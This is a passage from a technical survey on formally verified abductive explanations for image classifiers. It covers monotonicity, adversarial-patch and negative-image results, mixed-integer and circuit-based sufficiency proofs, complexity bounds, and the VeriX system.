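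Attacks on whole patches flip labels even more reliably. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021), attacks on more than four patches, about 2% of the image, fooled both a vision transformer and a ResNet almost every time. The transformer was easier to fool with a single patch, but it coped better with natural damage to patches. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, tested realistic patches on four transformers fine-tuned to detect whether a picture contains a person. The success rate ranged from 40.04% to 99.97%, and it was 65.17% for DINOv3, the newest of the four. Because this task has two classes, it would suit the brighter-or-darker test well. The patch would only need to be restricted to brightening in one run and darkening in another, but the published rates come from patches that could do both.

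### Negative images

Inverting an image, which replaces each value $x_i$ with $1-x_i$, gives a cleaner test, but a classifier that passes it violates monotonicity. For example, suppose a slim 1 would fit inside the hole of a 0, both in white on black. The negative of the 0 is white everywhere except on the ring, so it is at least as bright as the 1 at every pixel. If the classifier labels the 1 and the negative of the 0 correctly, there is an arrow from 1 to 0. The negative of the 1 is likewise at least as bright as the 0 at every pixel, so labeling those two correctly gives an arrow from 0 to 1. A value-monotone classifier can't have both arrows, so it must mislabel at least one of the four images.

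In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) trained networks on regular images and tested them on negatives. They also asked ten people to sort the traffic signs.

| Classifier | Images | Regular | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.21% | 34.65% |
| 9-layer network | CIFAR-10 photographs | 84.01% | 47.88% |
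| 8-layer network | German traffic signs | 98.54% | 12.66% |
| people | German traffic signs | 98.48% | 97.31% |

People don't classify traffic signs monotonically. The networks' low scores are not evidence that they violate monotonicity, since a monotone classifier would also have to fail on many negative images. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the better result on CIFAR-10 to its varied colours, because a network that has seen birds of many colours learns to rely less on any one colour.

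*On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* (2021) added two kinds of fixed contrast filter to a digit network, one for bright spots on dark surroundings and one for dark spots on bright surroundings. Inverting an image swaps the responses of the two kinds. After training on regular digits only, the network with these filters classified 93.9% of inverted digits correctly, compared with 29.0% for the plain network. Zeros and ones each make up about a tenth of the test digits, so even if every error had fallen on one of these two digits, the network with the filters would have recognised more than a third of that digit's inverted images. This network is not value monotone unless, among the digits it recognised when inverted, none of the ones fits inside any of the zeros, which seems very unlikely.

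Current models cope fairly well with inversion. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested nine vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. Inverting the colours lowered their scores by an average of 10.1 percentage points on MMBench, which mainly tests perception, and 1.4 points on MMMU-Pro, which relies more on reasoning. Removing the picture altogether lowered the MMBench score by 46.7 points, so inverted pictures still provided more than three quarters of the benefit of normal ones, although the paper calls the 10.1-point drop catastrophic. Suppose one picture is darker than another at every pixel, and the same question has a different right answer for each. A model that answers correctly for both pictures and both their negatives faces the same contradiction as the digit classifier. The averages don't identify such a set of four pictures, but they make it likely that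 one exists.

### Networks built to be monotone

Some image networks built with non-negative weights lose very little accuracy. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports that accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98.6% on MNIST, from 92.3% to 91.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.2% to 71.7% on CIFAR-100. However, the MNIST network applies the constraint only to its last, fully connected layers. Its convolutional filters keep weights of both signs, so its outputs need not be monotone in the pixels. The constraint made it harder to force a chosen wrong label with high confidence, but did not protect against attacks that accept any wrong label.

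Zimmermann and Loho describe a related design, the input-convex network, in which only the first layer may have negative weights. That layer can still detect contrast, so the network need not be monotone in the pixels either.

Constraining every layer is much more restrictive. A ReLU network with only non-negative weights computes a convex function, so it cannot represent $\min(a,b)$, which is monotone but not convex. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) concludes that the constraint severely limits which monotone functions ReLU networks can express. Four layers of units that switch abruptly from 0 to 1 remove this limit, though monotone networks may need far more neurons than unrestricted ones.

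Even a fully constrained network usually isn't a value-monotone classifier, because it computes one score per class and returns the class with the highest score. Suppose the score for class 1 is $a$ and the score for class 2 is $b$. At $(a, b) = (0.5, 0.4)$ the output is class 1. Raising $b$ to 0.6 changes it to class 2, and then raising $a$ to 0.7 changes it back, so the label is not monotone even though both scores are. A monotone label requires a single score cut into bands, as in the grading formula.

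With monotone scores, two runs of the network can still prove sufficiency, one on the darkest filling $v_L$ and one on the brightest filling $v_U$. If the score of class $c$ at $v_L$ is higher than every other class's score at $v_U$, no filling in between can change the class. The test can fail for a sufficient set, so a deletion algorithm that uses it returns a sufficient set that may not be minimal.

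Zimmermann and Loho use monotonicity differently, rewriting a trained ReLU network as the difference $g-h$ of two monotone networks by separating positive and negative contributions. They also trained such pairs from scratch on digits, giving $h$ the inverted image. The gradients of $g$ then highlighted strokes that were present, and those of $h$ highlighted strokes that were missing. Because the difference of two monotone functions need not be monotone, this form doesn't reduce accuracy, but it also doesn't restore the two-run test for the whole network.

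### How flips force explanations to grow

The direction of a flip doesn't affect the size of an abductive explanation (AXp). Every AXp shares a pixel with every CXp, so a pixel that can change the class on its own belongs to every AXp. Likewise, if some patch placed in a region can flip the class, every AXp contains at least one pixel of that region. In *Towards Formal XAI*, Bassan and Katz (2022) prove these results for single pixels and pairs and note that they extend to larger sets. The results also hold for monotone classifiers.

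If changing any one of $m$ disjoint regions alone can flip the class, every AXp has at least $m$ pixels, because it must include a pixel from each region and no pixel lies in two of them.

Suppose a 224×224 photograph is divided into 196 squares of 16×16 pixels, and in each of 120 squares a tester finds a patch that flips the label. Every AXp then contains at least one pixel from each of those squares, so at least 120 in total. If 60 individual pixels in 10 of those squares can each flip the label alone, every AXp must contain all 60, plus at least one pixel from each of the other 110 squares. This raises the minimum to 170 pixels, about 0.3% of the photograph. The bound is low because it counts only one pixel from each of those 110 squares, and the actual explanation may be far larger.

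The tester may design a new patch for each square. *Patch-Fool* (2022) found that a patch made for the centre of an image also works fairly well on neighbouring squares but poorly on distant ones, so reusing one patch would miss many flips. The success rates in the patch studies above can't be converted directly into explanation sizes, because they measure how many images flip, while the bound depends on how many separate places flip the same image.

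A sparse attack can also supply the regions. Each run changes 20 pixels, which later runs may not use. If 100 runs succeed, they have used 2,000 pixels, 4% of the photograph, and every AXp has at least 100 pixels. Confirming each flip takes one run of the classifier. Another attack might succeed where this one fails, so the bound may be too low but not too high.

Overlapping regions can give more than a count of disjoint ones. If three pixels can flip the class in any pair but not alone, no two of the three pairs are disjoint, yet an AXp needs two of the pixels to hit every pair. Bassan and Katz use a solver to find all the single pixels and pairs that can flip the class, and compute

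$$\text{lower bound} = |\text{single pixels}| + |\text{smallest set that hits every pair}|$$

where the pairs exclude pixels that flip the class alone. The queries for single pixels tend to be quick because all the other pixels stay fixed. If the bound is 5 and the deletion algorithm has found an AXp with 7 pixels, that AXp is at most 1.4 times as large as the smallest one.

Conversely, the scan of a zero with a three-pixel AXp can have at most three disjoint regions where changes flip its classification. All of this assumes that free pixels may take any value. If they may change only slightly, or if one masking colour replaces them all, only flips produced under the same restriction count.

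## Handwritten ones and threes: pixel sets proved against every possible image

Class flips can show that an explanation must be large, but they can't show that a given set of pixels is sufficient, because a proof of sufficiency has to cover every possible filling of the other pixels. Ignatiev and colleagues obtained such proofs for handwritten digits in their 2019 paper on abduction-based explanations. They trained networks to tell two digits apart, such as 1 from 3 or 1 from 7, using 28×28 grey-scale images from MNIST. Each network had a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 ReLU neurons. They did not require the networks to be monotone, and their method does not use monotonicity.

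### Turning a network into constraints

To test whether a set of pixels is sufficient, a solver searches for a counterexample. It takes constraints that describe the network, fix the chosen pixels at their original values and require the output to be the other digit. If the constraints have no solution, the set is sufficient. Otherwise, the solution gives values for the other pixels that change the class.

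Each neuron first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which is easy to write as a linear equation. The ReLU function is harder, because it keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with 0. Ignatiev and colleagues used an encoding that Fischetti and Jo published in 2018. For a neuron with weights $a_j$ and bias $b$, it adds an output $y$, a second number $s$ and a switch $z$:

$$\sum_j a_j x_j + b = y - s, \qquad y \ge 0,\quad s \ge 0,\quad z \in \{0,1\}$$

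$$z = 1 \;\rightarrow\; y \le 0, \qquad\qquad z = 0 \;\rightarrow\; s \le 0$$

If the sum is positive, $y$ equals it and $s$ is 0. If the sum is negative, $y$ is 0 and $s$ is the sum's absolute value. In one of the paper's examples, a neuron computes $2x_1 - x_2 - 1$. At the input $(1,0)$ the sum is 1, so $y=1$ and $s=0$. At $(0,1)$ the sum is $-2$, so $y=0$ and $s=2$. Without the switch, the equation would also allow $y=5$ and $s=7$ at the second input, and the neuron's output could be almost anything.

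This kind of problem, which has linear constraints and some variables restricted to whole numbers, is a *mixed-integer linear program*. The encoding can leave out the network's last step, which converts scores into probabilities, because that step never changes which class ranks highest.

The contrast detector is small enough to check by hand. Its first neuron receives $a-b$ and its second receives $b-a$. The detector outputs "edge" if $y_1+y_2$ exceeds 0.5. To test whether $\{a\}$ is sufficient for the image $(0.5,0.5)$, we fix $a=0.5$, let $b$ range from 0 to 1, and look for a solution with $y_1+y_2>0.5$. The two switches have four possible settings.

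| $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Outputs | Highest contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | both 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | $y_1 = 0.5-b$, $y_2 = 0$ | 0.5, at $b=0$ |
| 1 | 0 | $y_1 = 0$, $y_2 = b-0.5$ | 0.5, at $b=1$ |
| 0 | 0 | $y_1 = 0.5-b$, $y_2 = b-0.5$ | 0, since neither may be negative |

No setting gives a contrast above 0.5, so $\{a\}$ is sufficient. If $a$ is also free, the third setting allows $a=0$ and $b=1$, which gives a contrast of 1. The solver returns this edge, so the deletion algorithm keeps $a$. findAXp missed this edge because it tries only the darkest and the brightest filling.

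Once all the switches are set, the network is a linear function of the pixels, and finding the worst filling is a routine calculation if grey values vary continuously. The number of settings doubles with each neuron, from 32,768 for 15 hidden neurons to 1,048,576 for 20. A solver can usually skip most of them by leaving some switches undecided, calculating a limit on how far ahead the other digit could get, and discarding the whole group of settings if that limit is too low.

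### About 500 pixels in 53 seconds

Ignatiev and colleagues ran the deletion algorithm on a laptop with CPLEX, a commercial mixed-integer solver. One explanation took 52.86 seconds on average. The algorithm tests each of the 784 pixels once, so a single proof or counterexample took about 0.07 seconds. SMT solvers, which combine logical search with arithmetic, handled most of the paper's small tabular datasets of 9 to 32 features but didn't produce an explanation for any MNIST image within an hour.

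The explanations were large, with average sizes ranging from 46.4% to 80.3% of the pixels and a mean of 63.92%, or about 501 pixels. An explanation of 501 pixels leaves 283 free. With 256 grey levels per pixel, those can be filled in $2^{2264}$ ways, and the classifier predicts the same digit for all of them.

It is unclear whether much smaller explanations exist. The hitting-set method for finding a smallest one did not finish within an hour for any MNIST image, with either kind of solver. It did finish on nine of the twelve small tables, none of which had more than 22 features. On a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, subset-minimal explanations averaged 11.42 features and the smallest ones averaged 9.39. On a glass dataset with nine features, the averages were 7.82 and 7.68. Ignatiev and colleagues conclude that subset-minimal explanations are usually only slightly larger than the smallest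 ones. This may not hold for images, which have far more features.

### Three explanations of the same "1"

The deletion algorithm can produce very different pictures for the same image and network. Ignatiev and colleagues ran it in three orders on a 1 and on a 3:

- Going from the top left corner to the bottom right freed the top of the image and kept the bottom.
- Starting with the pixels farthest from the centre favoured the middle of the image.
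- Starting with the dark pixels favoured the light ones.

All three results are AXps with equally strong guarantees. The researchers concede that the first gives no reasonable hint of why the image got its label.

A simplified case shows how this happens. Suppose the correct digit's score leads by 1, and each of ten pixels can independently reduce that lead by at most 0.3. Any three can be freed, because together they reduce the lead by at most 0.9, but freeing a fourth could change the predicted class. The algorithm therefore frees the first three pixels it tries and keeps the other seven. There are 120 possible AXps, and which one it returns depends only on the order in which it tries the pixels. In the actual networks the effects of pixels interact, but pixels are still easiest to free early, when almost all the others are fixed. A picture of one AXp should therefore not be read as a map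 of the pixels the network relied on.

None of the three explanations of the 1 follows its stroke exactly. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that the area of a 1 often lies inside the area of some 3. If an explanation fixed only the white pixels of the stroke, the remaining pixels could take values that complete the 3. An explanation therefore has to include some of the black background. A saliency map that highlights only the stroke omits these background pixels, which are part of the reason for the classification.

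### Networks compiled into circuits

*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* avoids the solver by translating a network into a logical circuit. Its inputs are black or white, and each neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, so every neuron computes a yes/no function of yes/no inputs. For example, a neuron that outputs 1 when

$$1.15\,A + 0.95\,B - 1.05\,C \ge 0.52$$

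does so in two cases: either $C$ is 0 and at least one of $A$ and $B$ is 1, or all three are 1. Connecting the neurons' circuits in the same way as the neurons gives a circuit for the whole network. A compiler then rewrites this circuit as a *sentential decision diagram*, a form in which one can check quickly whether any input produces a given output. The compilation can be slow and the diagram can be huge, but after that, each sufficiency test is cheap.

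The network for handwritten zeros and ones was converted into a diagram with 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges that gives the same decision as the network on all $2^{256}$ possible images. The diagram can be used to find smallest explanations, which the solver-based method could not do for MNIST. The smallest explanation of the 0 is just three white pixels. The explanation of the 1 contains two white pixels in the centre and patches of black pixels to the left and right of the digit, so this network also relies on black background to recognise a 1.

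The mixture of colours gives another proof that the network is not value monotone. Suppose a two-class classifier is monotone, an image has the lower class, and one of the image's AXps contains a white pixel.

1. Without that pixel the set is not sufficient, so some filling gives an image of the higher class.
2. Turning the pixel white in that image can only brighten it, so the class stays the higher one.
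3. The image now agrees with the original on the whole AXp, so it must have the lower class, which is a contradiction.

An AXp for the lower class therefore cannot contain white pixels, and by the same argument an AXp for the higher class cannot contain black ones. The explanation of the 1 contains both, so the classifier cannot be monotone, whichever digit ranks higher.

Compilation can become infeasible even for a single neuron. The same researchers compiled single neurons that read all 256 pixels directly, and the diagrams grew exponentially with the number of decimal digits in the weights. With five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory. Rounding the weights to two digits kept the diagrams manageable, and the neurons still classified 98.6% of the test images correctly. A single neuron is a linear classifier, so testing sufficiency for it takes only a short sum. Compiling a diagram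 takes far more time and memory than finding one explanation requires, because the diagram also supports harder tasks, such as counting all the images of a class.

### Do abductive explanations need a monotone model?

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* claims that abductive explanations are effectively computable only for monotonic or linear models. Decision trees already contradict this claim, but they are rarely used to classify photographs. The digit networks are image classifiers, and they contradict it too. The compiled network is provably not monotone, and the solver did not rely on monotonicity for the MNIST networks, even if one of them happens to be monotone.

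The claim cites work by Marques-Silva and colleagues, who proved that monotonicity is enough for a fast method on monotone classifiers, but not that it is necessary. According to the more careful related-work discussion in the causal paper, logic-based methods "usually" require strong assumptions of monotonicity or linearity. That discussion also cites the 2019 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues, whose experiments are a counterexample to the stronger claim.

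The claim is more convincing when limited to worst cases. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compared how hard it is to explain different two-class models with yes/no features.

| Model | Is a given set sufficient? | Is there a sufficient set with at most $k$ features? |
|---|---|---|
| Single linear neuron | polynomial time | polynomial time |
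| Decision diagram that tests no feature twice on a path | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |

A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that is quick to check. Here the proof is a filling that changes the class. No known type of proof for "yes" answers is short in every case. Because the problem is coNP-complete, a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every other problem in coNP.

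ReLU networks reach this level because they can compute any logical formula. With inputs of 0 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ computes "not $x$", and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+\dots+x_n-(n-1))$ computes "$x_1$ and … and $x_n$". These two operations are enough to build any formula. The empty set of features is then sufficient exactly when the formula has the same value for every input, and checking whether that value is always "true" is a standard coNP-complete problem. Barceló and colleagues note that their hardness results need only a small, fixed number of layers, so keeping a network shallow doesn't avoid the problem.

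The first two rows of the table don't require monotonicity. A linear neuron can have weights of both signs, and a decision diagram can compute any yes/no function, although it may need an enormous number of nodes. For the linear neuron, even a smallest explanation is easy to find. You can rank the features by how much they support the decision, then add them in that order until they guarantee it.

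The causal paper states that the decision problem for abductive explanations is co-NP-complete, so some cases are probably very hard, but not necessarily all of them. In the MNIST experiment, the average sufficiency test took a fraction of a second.

Sufficiency tests take much longer as networks grow. The largest MNIST network had 20 hidden neurons, while a ResNet-50 applies ReLU to millions of values for every photograph. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reports that mixed-integer solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware. If each extra neuron doubled the solving time, a millionfold speed-up would allow only 20 more neurons in the same time. Solving time doesn't always grow that fast for real networks, but Vidal and Ferry also call scalability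 an important challenge.

Abductive explanations don't require an image classifier to be monotone or linear, but exact ones have so far been computed only for small classifiers. Even when the computation succeeds, an explanation with 501 pixels is hard for a person to use.

### Most fillings are noise

AXps are this large partly because they have to hold even for images that no camera or pen would produce. Almost all of the $2^{2264}$ fillings of an average MNIST explanation look like static. If a set of pixels fails only because some pattern of static would flip the class, a user may reasonably not care. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations*, a common criticism is that a guarantee over the entire domain is so rigid that explanations can become excessively large or uninformative.

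The edges of the MNIST images probably make this worse. The digits sit in the middle of the frame, so many pixels near the edge are black in every training image. If black is coded as 0, the weights on those pixels don't affect the network's output during training, so they stay at their random starting values unless training also shrinks unused weights. A filling can turn all of these pixels white, and the random weights may then be enough to flip the class. To prevent this, an AXp has to fix pixels that carry no information about the digit. This may be why the first explanation of the 1 kept the bottom of the image.

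Statements about all possible images can also be misleading about real ones. In the work on compiled circuits, two networks were trained to tell 1 from 2, and the smallest number of pixels that had to change to flip the class was calculated for each image. For the better network, this number averaged 11.77 over all $2^{256}$ images but only 4.47 over the real digits in the test set, so its decisions were much easier to overturn on handwriting than on noise.

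On the other hand, a guarantee over every possible image also covers the plausible ones. The three white pixels that guarantee a prediction of zero do so even when the rest of the image shows a 1. This is a real defect in the network, and a user who looked only at ordinary zeros and ones would never discover it.

### Allowing only possible images

The definition of an AXp can be changed so that it ignores impossible images. Let $\mathcal{C}(x)$ mean that the image $x$ satisfies some set of constraints. A set $X$ is then sufficient under the constraints if

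$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \Big[\mathcal{C}(x) \wedge \bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

As before, an explanation is a subset-minimal set of this kind. The superset property still holds by the same proof, because fixing more pixels cannot allow any new images, so the deletion algorithm works unchanged. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* proves that every ordinary AXp contains an AXp under the constraints, so the constraints can make explanations smaller.

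For MNIST, one could require the pixels at the edge to be black. Fixing those pixels would then exclude no further images, so no minimal explanation would include them. This is easy for a mixed-integer solver because each requirement adds one linear constraint. It is much harder to specify what makes an image look like handwriting. One could train a second network to recognise plausible digits and add it to the constraints, but the solver would have to handle two networks, and the guarantee would depend on how well the second network recognises plausible digits.

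Constraints can also produce explanations that contain only features the classifier ignores. In a version of one of the paper's examples, an image has two black-and-white pixels, $p$ and $q$. The classifier outputs "dark" if $p$ is black and ignores $q$. The constraint is that whenever $p$ is white, $q$ is white too. In an image with two black pixels, fixing $q$ at black forces $p$ to be black, so $\{q\}$ is an explanation even though the classifier never uses $q$. In a larger example, the classifier again uses only one feature, and the constraint sets this feature to 1 exactly when at least half of the others are 1. If there are ten others, all equal to 1, then 252 explanations leave out the feature the classifier uses and only one includes it.

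Cooper and Amgoud deal with this by comparing *coverage*, the set of allowed images that match an explanation. Fixing $p$ at black covers two allowed images, since $q$ can be black or white. Fixing $q$ at black covers only one of the two. Their coverage-based explanations exclude any sufficient set whose coverage is strictly contained in that of another, so only $\{p\}$ remains. In the larger example, the same rule reduces 253 explanations to one. But checking whether a sufficient set passes this test is $\Pi_2^P$-complete, one level above coNP. This is a serious drawback for a neural network whose ordinary sufficiency tests are already slow.

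They also propose a much faster variant, which tests pixel sets only against the images in a dataset. With $m$ images and $n$ pixels, one sufficiency test takes $O(mn)$ time, and finding an explanation takes $O(mn^2)$. The method needs only the class of each image, so it works for a network of any size.

But the guarantee then doesn't cover images outside the dataset, and explanations can contradict each other. Cooper and Amgoud give the example of a classifier that sorts animals into mammals and others. The explanation for a mouse might be that it produces milk, and for an eagle that it lays eggs. Both explanations can hold throughout a dataset that has no platypus, but a platypus does both, so the explanations imply different classes for it. This can't happen with ordinary AXps, because an image that matched both explanations would need two classes at once.

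The dataset variant is even weaker for grey-scale images. If a pixel of a 1 has a grey level that no 3 in the dataset has at the same place, that pixel alone is a sufficient set, but we learn almost nothing from it about how the network recognises a 1. In a larger dataset, a single pixel would be sufficient by accident less often, but a few pixels together would often still single out one image.

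Another approach considers all fillings but allows some to change the class. It counts a set as sufficient if a random filling preserves the class with probability at least $\delta$. The superset property then fails, as the contrast detector shows. Suppose the image is $(0,0)$, which is flat, and free pixels vary uniformly and independently. With both pixels free, the class stays flat with probability 0.75. With only one pixel fixed at 0, the other must be at most 0.5, so the probability falls to 0.5. With both fixed, it is 1. For $\delta = 0.7$, the empty set and the pair are therefore sufficient, but neither single pixel is. The deletion algorithm starts with the pair, can't free either pixel, and returns both, although the correct answer is the empty set.

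*Unifying Formal Explanations* reports that finding even a subset-minimal explanation of this probabilistic kind is NP-hard for decision trees, although their ordinary AXps are easy to find. Allowing an explanation to fail on a few images can therefore make it harder to find. The deletion algorithm still works if the explanation must instead hold for every image on a fixed list.

For images, the simplest constraint limits how far each free pixel may move from its original value. It takes two linear inequalities per pixel and keeps the superset property. A small limit excludes most of the static, but it also excludes the fillings that draw a 3 around a 1, so an explanation no longer needs to include black background pixels to rule them out.

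## Digits and traffic signs: pixel sets proved against small changes

A *distance-restricted explanation* only has to withstand small changes to the free pixels. Choose a distance $\varepsilon$ and ignore every image in which some pixel lies further than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. A set $X$ is sufficient at $\varepsilon$ if

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \Big[\max_i |x_i - v_i| \le \varepsilon \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

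and a distance-restricted explanation is a subset-minimal set of this kind. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a free pixel whose value is 0.5 can take any value from 0.45 to 0.55.

Fixing more pixels still only removes images from consideration, so the superset property holds and the deletion algorithm works as before. Neither needs value monotonicity, and the contrast detector, which lacks it, has a distance-restricted explanation for every image and every $\varepsilon$. For example, the detector labels the image $(0.4, 0.4)$ flat, and the label changes once the contrast exceeds 0.5. The contrast can reach $\varepsilon$ if one pixel is free, and $2\varepsilon$ if both are free, because they can move apart.

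| $\varepsilon$ | Explanations of $(0.4, 0.4)$ |
|---|---|
| up to 0.25 | $\emptyset$ |
| above 0.25, up to 0.5 | $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ |
| above 0.5 | $\{a,b\}$ |

The two-run shortcut still fails on this detector. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ the darkest allowed image is $(0.1, 0.1)$ and the brightest is $(0.7, 0.7)$. Both are flat, so findAXp would free both pixels, but $(0.1, 0.7)$ is also allowed and is an edge. A proof still has to cover every allowed image between these extremes. A small $\varepsilon$ makes the proof easier because the inputs of many neurons can no longer change sign, which fixes whether their ReLUs are active before the search begins.

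If no change within $\varepsilon$ alters the class, the image is *robust* at $\varepsilon$ and the empty set is the only explanation. Raising $\varepsilon$ adds images to check, so it can disqualify a sufficient set but never create one. Once $\varepsilon$ covers the full range of pixel values, it no longer restricts the images, and the explanation is an ordinary AXp. Below that point, a set proved sufficient at one $\varepsilon$ may not be sufficient at a larger one. In the table, $\{a\}$ is sufficient at 0.5 but not at 0.51.

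The deletion algorithm can return a smaller set as $\varepsilon$ grows, even though the smallest sufficient set can't shrink. Suppose three pixels $p$, $q$ and $r$ are black, and the class changes when $p(1+q+r)$ exceeds 0.5. At $\varepsilon = 0.45$ the algorithm can free $p$, but then it must keep $q$ and $r$, because freeing either one would let the product reach $0.45 \times 1.45$, or about 0.65. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$ it must keep $p$. The product is then always 0, so the algorithm can free $q$ and $r$. The larger $\varepsilon$ gives an explanation with one pixel instead of two.

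### Nine pixels, nine questions

Wu and colleagues built VeriX, a system that runs the deletion algorithm with this definition. It uses Marabou, a *verifier*, which is a program that proves properties of neural networks. For each pixel, VeriX checks whether the class stays the same when this pixel and all those already freed change by up to $\varepsilon$ while the rest stay fixed. Marabou either proves that it does or returns a counterexample, an image within these limits that the network classifies differently.

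They illustrate the procedure with an input of nine features:

| Pixel under test | Pixels allowed to move | Does the class hold? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | free |
| 2 | 1, 2 | yes | free |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | yes | free |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | no | keep |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | no | keep |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | yes | free |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | yes | free |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 | no | keep |
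| 9 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 9 | yes | free |

The explanation is $\{4, 5, 8\}$. The procedure also produces a counterexample for each of these pixels without extra computation. The counterexample for pixel 4 differs from the original image only in pixels 1 to 4. It must change pixel 4, because the verifier had already proved that changing only the first three can't alter the class.

These counterexamples also make it easy to check that the explanation is minimal, by running the classifier on three images. Pixels 1, 2 and 3 are still free at the end, so releasing pixel 4 would allow its counterexample again. Sufficiency is harder to check independently because it rests on the verifier's proof.

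The counterexamples also help show what each pixel does. In the explanation of a handwritten 1, Wu and colleagues mark which pixels have counterexamples that the network classifies as an 8, a 5 or a 2.

Because the order in which pixels are tried affects the result, VeriX first estimates how much each pixel matters by changing it alone and recording how far the network's confidence in the class falls. It then tries to free the least sensitive pixels first. The trial change sets the pixel to 0 for traffic signs but inverts it for digits, because most of a digit image's background is already 0. This step takes about one run of the classifier per pixel, which is little computation compared with the proofs.

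### What the small-change proofs cost

Wu and colleagues tested VeriX on a network that recognises digits with 92.26% accuracy and one that recognises ten kinds of German traffic sign with 93.83% accuracy. They set $\varepsilon$ to 5% of the pixel range for the digits and 0.5% for the signs. The table gives average explanation sizes and times, and includes Anchors and LIME for comparison. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image.

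| Method | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| VeriX, sensitivity order | 180.6 pixels, 175 s | 357.0 pixels, 854 s |
| VeriX, random order | 294.2 pixels, 157 s | 383.5 pixels, 814 s |
| Anchors | 494.9 pixels, 13 s | 557.7 pixels, 26 s |
| LIME | 432.8 pixels, 9 s | 452.9 pixels, 8 s |

The sensitivity order helped much more on the digits than on the signs. For each of the first ten digits in the test set, Wu and colleagues also tried 100 random orders, and the sensitivity order almost always gave a smaller explanation. They suggest it as a practical way to approach the smallest explanation, but it isn't guaranteed to get close.

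The comparison with Anchors is less fair than it looks, because the two methods were judged on different kinds of change. Wu and colleagues tested the Anchors explanations by overlaying them on other images from the same dataset. With 1,000 such changes per image, only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 sign explanations preserved the class every time. The 100% they report for VeriX refers to its proof, which covers changes of at most 5% or 0.5%. A background from another image can change pixels by far more. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.5% allows only an imperceptible change of one level in each colour value on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

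The networks were also small. Wu and colleagues contrast them with those in the 2019 experiments on ones and threes. Their digit network has two hidden layers of ten neurons. Their sign network has two convolutional layers, but its specification gives these layers no activation function, so they are linear. Only the 20 neurons in the next layer apply ReLU. Both networks therefore have 20 ReLUs, no more than the largest network in 2019, but they handle ten classes rather than two, and the sign images are larger and in colour.

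Proofs get slower as $\varepsilon$ grows. At $\varepsilon = 3\%$, proofs for a similar convolutional network for traffic signs took 12,935 seconds per image, or about three and a half hours.

VeriX also works for networks that output a number. In one example, a network estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline, using 27×54 grey-scale images from a camera on the right wing. The definition here requires the estimate to change by no more than a chosen amount $\delta$, rather than requiring the class to stay the same. At $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the explanations follow the centreline and a more distant line, but they also include an area at the bottom of the image with no line in it. Wu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the network has to detect where the centreline is absent as well as where it is present. At $\varepsilon = 3\%$, explanations took 115 seconds per image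 for a small fully connected network and almost two and a half hours for a convolutional one.

They suggest that the estimate will stay acceptable under modest changes, such as those caused by weather. The proof doesn't support this, because it holds the pixels in the explanation at exactly their original values, and weather would change those too. If the explanation isn't empty, some change of at most 5% across the whole image moves the estimate by more than $\delta$.

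### Why black background pixels stay in

If pixels outside the explanation can take any value, an explanation of a 1 must include some background pixels, because turning them white could complete a 3. At $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the allowed changes are too small to create a stroke, yet VeriX's explanations of digits still contain scattered background pixels.

The likely reason is that small changes add up. Each first-layer neuron in a fully connected network takes a weighted sum of all 784 pixels. Brightening 400 black pixels by 0.05 adds as much to an equally weighted sum as turning 20 of them fully white. The change does the most damage if it brightens only the pixels whose weights favour another digit. A person would see a faint haze at most, but the other digit's score could overtake the predicted digit's. The algorithm has to keep enough background pixels fixed to prevent this. With a smaller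 $\varepsilon$, each free pixel can contribute less, so more pixels can usually be free at once.

Convolutional layers seem to make explanations less scattered. The explanations of traffic signs lie mostly on the sign itself, although for "road work" and "no passing" they lie in the white area around the dark shapes. The sign experiments also used a much smaller $\varepsilon$, which could explain the difference. But Wu and colleagues found that explanations of digits were less scattered for convolutional networks too.

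They also show how the free pixels of one handwritten 0 increase as $\varepsilon$ falls from 100% to 5%. The pixels that become free late, or not at all, roughly trace the shape of the digit. At 1% the image is robust, so every pixel is free. Such a map relies on pixels staying free as $\varepsilon$ falls. Separate runs of the algorithm don't guarantee this, as the example with $p$, $q$ and $r$ shows. Starting each run with the pixels that were free at the larger $\varepsilon$ does guarantee it, because those pixels can all be free at the smaller one too.

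### When the verifier returns "unknown"

A *complete* verifier always ends with a proof or a counterexample, while an *incomplete* one may also return "unknown". The simplest incomplete verifiers calculate a range for each neuron and pass the ranges to the next layer.

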